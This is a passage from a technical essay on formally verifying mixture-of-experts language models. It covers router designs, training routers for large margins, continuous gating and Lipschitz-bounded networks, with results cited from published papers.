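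Reducing the total number of experts also lowers quality. In Roller and colleagues' single routed layer, going from 128 experts to 16 raised perplexity from 23.58 to 24.13 with a learned router and from 22.95 to 24.06 with token routing. Under token routing, though, having fewer experts does not help verification, because the prompt leaves only one routing pattern to check in either case.

Wong and colleagues instead use a narrower router, which compresses the token's vector to r numbers and scores the experts from those. On a task that involves memorising a phone book, with 192 experts and four active, a router with r = 16 matched an ordinary one. They prove that, for a fixed number of active experts, r only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of experts to keep every selection possible. A narrow router therefore does not necessarily remove any patterns, but a verifier could split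 the ranges of 16 numbers instead of those of a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries.

A router can also be a decision tree in which each test compares a linear function of the token's vector with a threshold. A balanced tree with 64 leaves applies six tests to each token. Each leaf can assign one expert or a fixed set of six, so there are 64 possible selections per layer and 2^162 patterns over 27 layers, as with top-1 routing. But the cells are much simpler, because six inequalities define a leaf, compared with 63 for a top-1 cell and 348 for a top-6 cell. If a verifier can show that the first test has the same result for every input in the set, it eliminates half the leaves.

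At least one language model has used trees successfully. In *Exponentially Faster Language Modelling*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023) arranged the 4,095 neurons of each feedforward layer in a binary tree, so that each token uses only the 12 neurons on its path. They report performance on par with similar BERT models, an older type of model for classifying text. Their neurons still apply a nonlinear activation function, so a version for verification would need linear neurons instead.

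### Training for large router margins

A designer can leave all 2^706 patterns possible and train the router so that only one of them occurs near each prompt. Based on the earlier test for a box of size e, training could penalise any selected expert u and rejected expert v for which

(sᵤ − sᵥ) / ‖rᵤ − rᵥ‖₁ < e.

In the earlier three-expert example, A leads C by 1 and the norm is 5, so the ratio is 0.2. A target of e = 0.3 would push the router to widen the gap. Without the division by the norm, training could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the router's weights. The target is harder to meet in deeper layers, because e would have to cover every movement that the earlier layers can produce.

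Large margins also limit how many different selections a router can make. Wong and colleagues consider a router that compresses the token's vector to r numbers, where the compressed vector and each expert's vector have length at most 1. They prove that it can make at most (1 + 2/η)^r different selections with a margin of at least η. This is because compressed vectors that lead to different selections must be at least η apart, and a ball of radius 1 can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. With r = 8 and η = 0.5, the limit is 5⁸ = 390,625 selections, compared with about 75 million possible sets of six experts.

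No published work seems to train router margins for verification, but researchers have done the equivalent for ReLUs and tested the results with verifiers. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l × u),

where l and u are the limits of the neuron's input. The product l × u is negative when the neuron is unstable, so minimising the penalty pushes both limits to the same side of zero. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from setting many weights to zero.

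*Linearity Grafting* (2022) replaces ReLUs that matter little for accuracy with linear functions, then trains the slopes and constants of those functions to recover performance. This improved certified robustness on the image dataset CIFAR-10 by more than 30%, without certified training, and extended complete verification to networks with 17 million parameters. The method is a close precedent for linear experts because it removes nonlinearity where accuracy depends little on it.

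Certified training goes further by putting a verifier's bounds into the training objective. Early versions propagated the whole input box, which forced many neurons to be stable but reduced accuracy. *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (2023) instead propagates a small box around a point that an attack found inside the larger one. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, this gave about 79% ordinary accuracy and 63% certified accuracy. Even after certified training, some proofs in Kaulen's benchmark timed out.

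The same approach could include router gaps in the training objective. But training would be awkward at the routing boundaries, where a tiny change in a score makes the layer's output jump.

### Gates that close before the switch

The jump disappears if an expert's contribution is already zero when the router drops that expert. With constant gate weights, this requires the experts to agree at the boundary, so the layer can compute very little.

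To see why, take a top-1 layer with at least three linear experts, and suppose that every pair shares a boundary. Two experts must return the same output wherever their scores tie, so the difference between their outputs must be a fixed vector times the difference between their scores. Comparing three experts whose boundaries are not parallel shows that the same vector c applies to every pair. The layer therefore computes

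a linear map of x + c × (the highest score).

Such a layer adds only one nonlinear number per token, however many experts it has. Running many of these layers in parallel would add more, but each would have its own routing choice, which would multiply the number of routing patterns again.

A more flexible solution lets the gate weights vary. Each selected expert's weight can be its score minus the highest rejected score. With scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 and k = 2, the weights are 1.8 and 1.1. As the second and third scores approach each other, the second expert's weight falls to zero. If the third score then passes the second, the third expert replaces the second, with a weight that starts from zero.

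Branch and bound works on ReLUs because the error shrinks with the input box, and multiplying the winner's output by its lead restores this property. In the earlier example, the output jumped by 1.6 at (0.8, 1.2), where A and C tie. Near that point, the lead is |3x₁ − 2x₂|. If each coordinate moves by at most 0.01, the lead is at most 0.05, and interval bounds put the multiplied output between −0.021 and 0.062. If each moves by at most 0.001, the range shrinks to between −0.002 and 0.006. A verifier can therefore make the bounds as tight as necessary by splitting the inputs into smaller boxes.

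Continuity complicates verification in two ways. The gate weights are now linear in the input, so the layer is quadratic, like sgatlin. The weights also depend on which rejected expert scores highest. For k = 6 there are 58 candidates, and listing them all would raise the number of routing patterns from 2^706 to about 2^864. A verifier could avoid this by bounding the highest rejected score as a single number.

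*ReMoE* (2024) uses a simpler continuous gate, a ReLU applied to each expert's score, and reports better language modelling than with top-k routing. Each expert switches on or off independently, as in the MOLTs that Lindsey and colleagues trained, so 64 experts allow 2^64 selections per layer and 2^1,728 patterns over 27 layers, more than with top-k routing. Nobody has compared the two kinds of gate with a verifier, so it is unknown whether the ReLU gate would make verification faster overall.

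### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The main rival approach avoids counting patterns altogether. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance e moves its output by at most L × e. Suppose a classifier's two highest scores differ by M. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show that its answer cannot change while the input moves by no more than

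M / (√2 × L),

where distance is ordinary straight-line distance. With M = 2 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.41. One run of the network gives M, and the designer already knows L, so the certificate needs no relaxation, splitting or solver.

It is hard to build an accurate network with a small known Lipschitz constant. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so designers usually limit each layer's constant to 1. An orthogonal matrix has a constant of exactly 1 because it preserves the distances between vectors. Training must also produce a large gap between the two highest scores, since a constant of 1 is of little use if they nearly tie.

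*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. The networks combine orthogonal matrices with an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries. They mix information between positions by shifting part of each vector to a neighbouring position. The training updates keep the matrices orthogonal, with occasional corrections for numerical errors.

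On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the two-billion-parameter models gave these results:

| Certified radius | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz model in their comparison certified 14.2% of images at a radius of 1. These networks are far larger than most of those that complete verifiers handle, and their size adds no cases to a proof. But ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. The radius also limits the change to the image as a whole, and a change of size 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values alters each by less than 1/255.

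These certificates guarantee only that an answer stays the same for nearby inputs, and Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong answer can receive one too. A Lipschitz bound also cannot show, for example, that a router never selects a particular expert for any prompt in a large set. A solver can in principle answer such questions exactly.

Attention is the main obstacle to applying this method to language models. The product of query and key grows faster than the vectors do, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Some designs replace the product with a distance or a cosine similarity. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models, and Hu and colleagues avoided attention for this reason.

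In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a language model loses when its Lipschitz bound is enforced. They modified attention and the residual connections, removed normalisation and limited the weight matrices throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10^264, which makes any radius calculated from it effectively zero.

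The true constant may be far smaller, because Newhouse and colleagues combine the worst cases of the individual components. On one batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one. This suggests the constrained model operates far from its theoretical worst case but does not prove a better bound. The method currently scales to billion-parameter image classifiers but does not provide useful certificates for competitive language models.

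Lipschitz bounds and routing could still work together. A routed layer that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small each expert's constant is, so the simplest combination would need continuous gates. Another option would be to limit the constant only while the routing pattern stays fixed. If every layer had a constant of at most 1 under that condition, an input change of size e could not move any token's vector by more than e. The pattern would then stay fixed whenever each selected expert u led each rejected expert v by more than

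e × ‖rᵤ − rᵥ‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. One run of the model would supply all the gaps, and 9,396 comparisons per token would check them for 27 layers with 6 of 64 experts. This would combine large router margins with Lipschitz-bounded experts and require no enumeration of patterns. It remains a proposal, and it would need a replacement for standard attention that keeps the model accurate.
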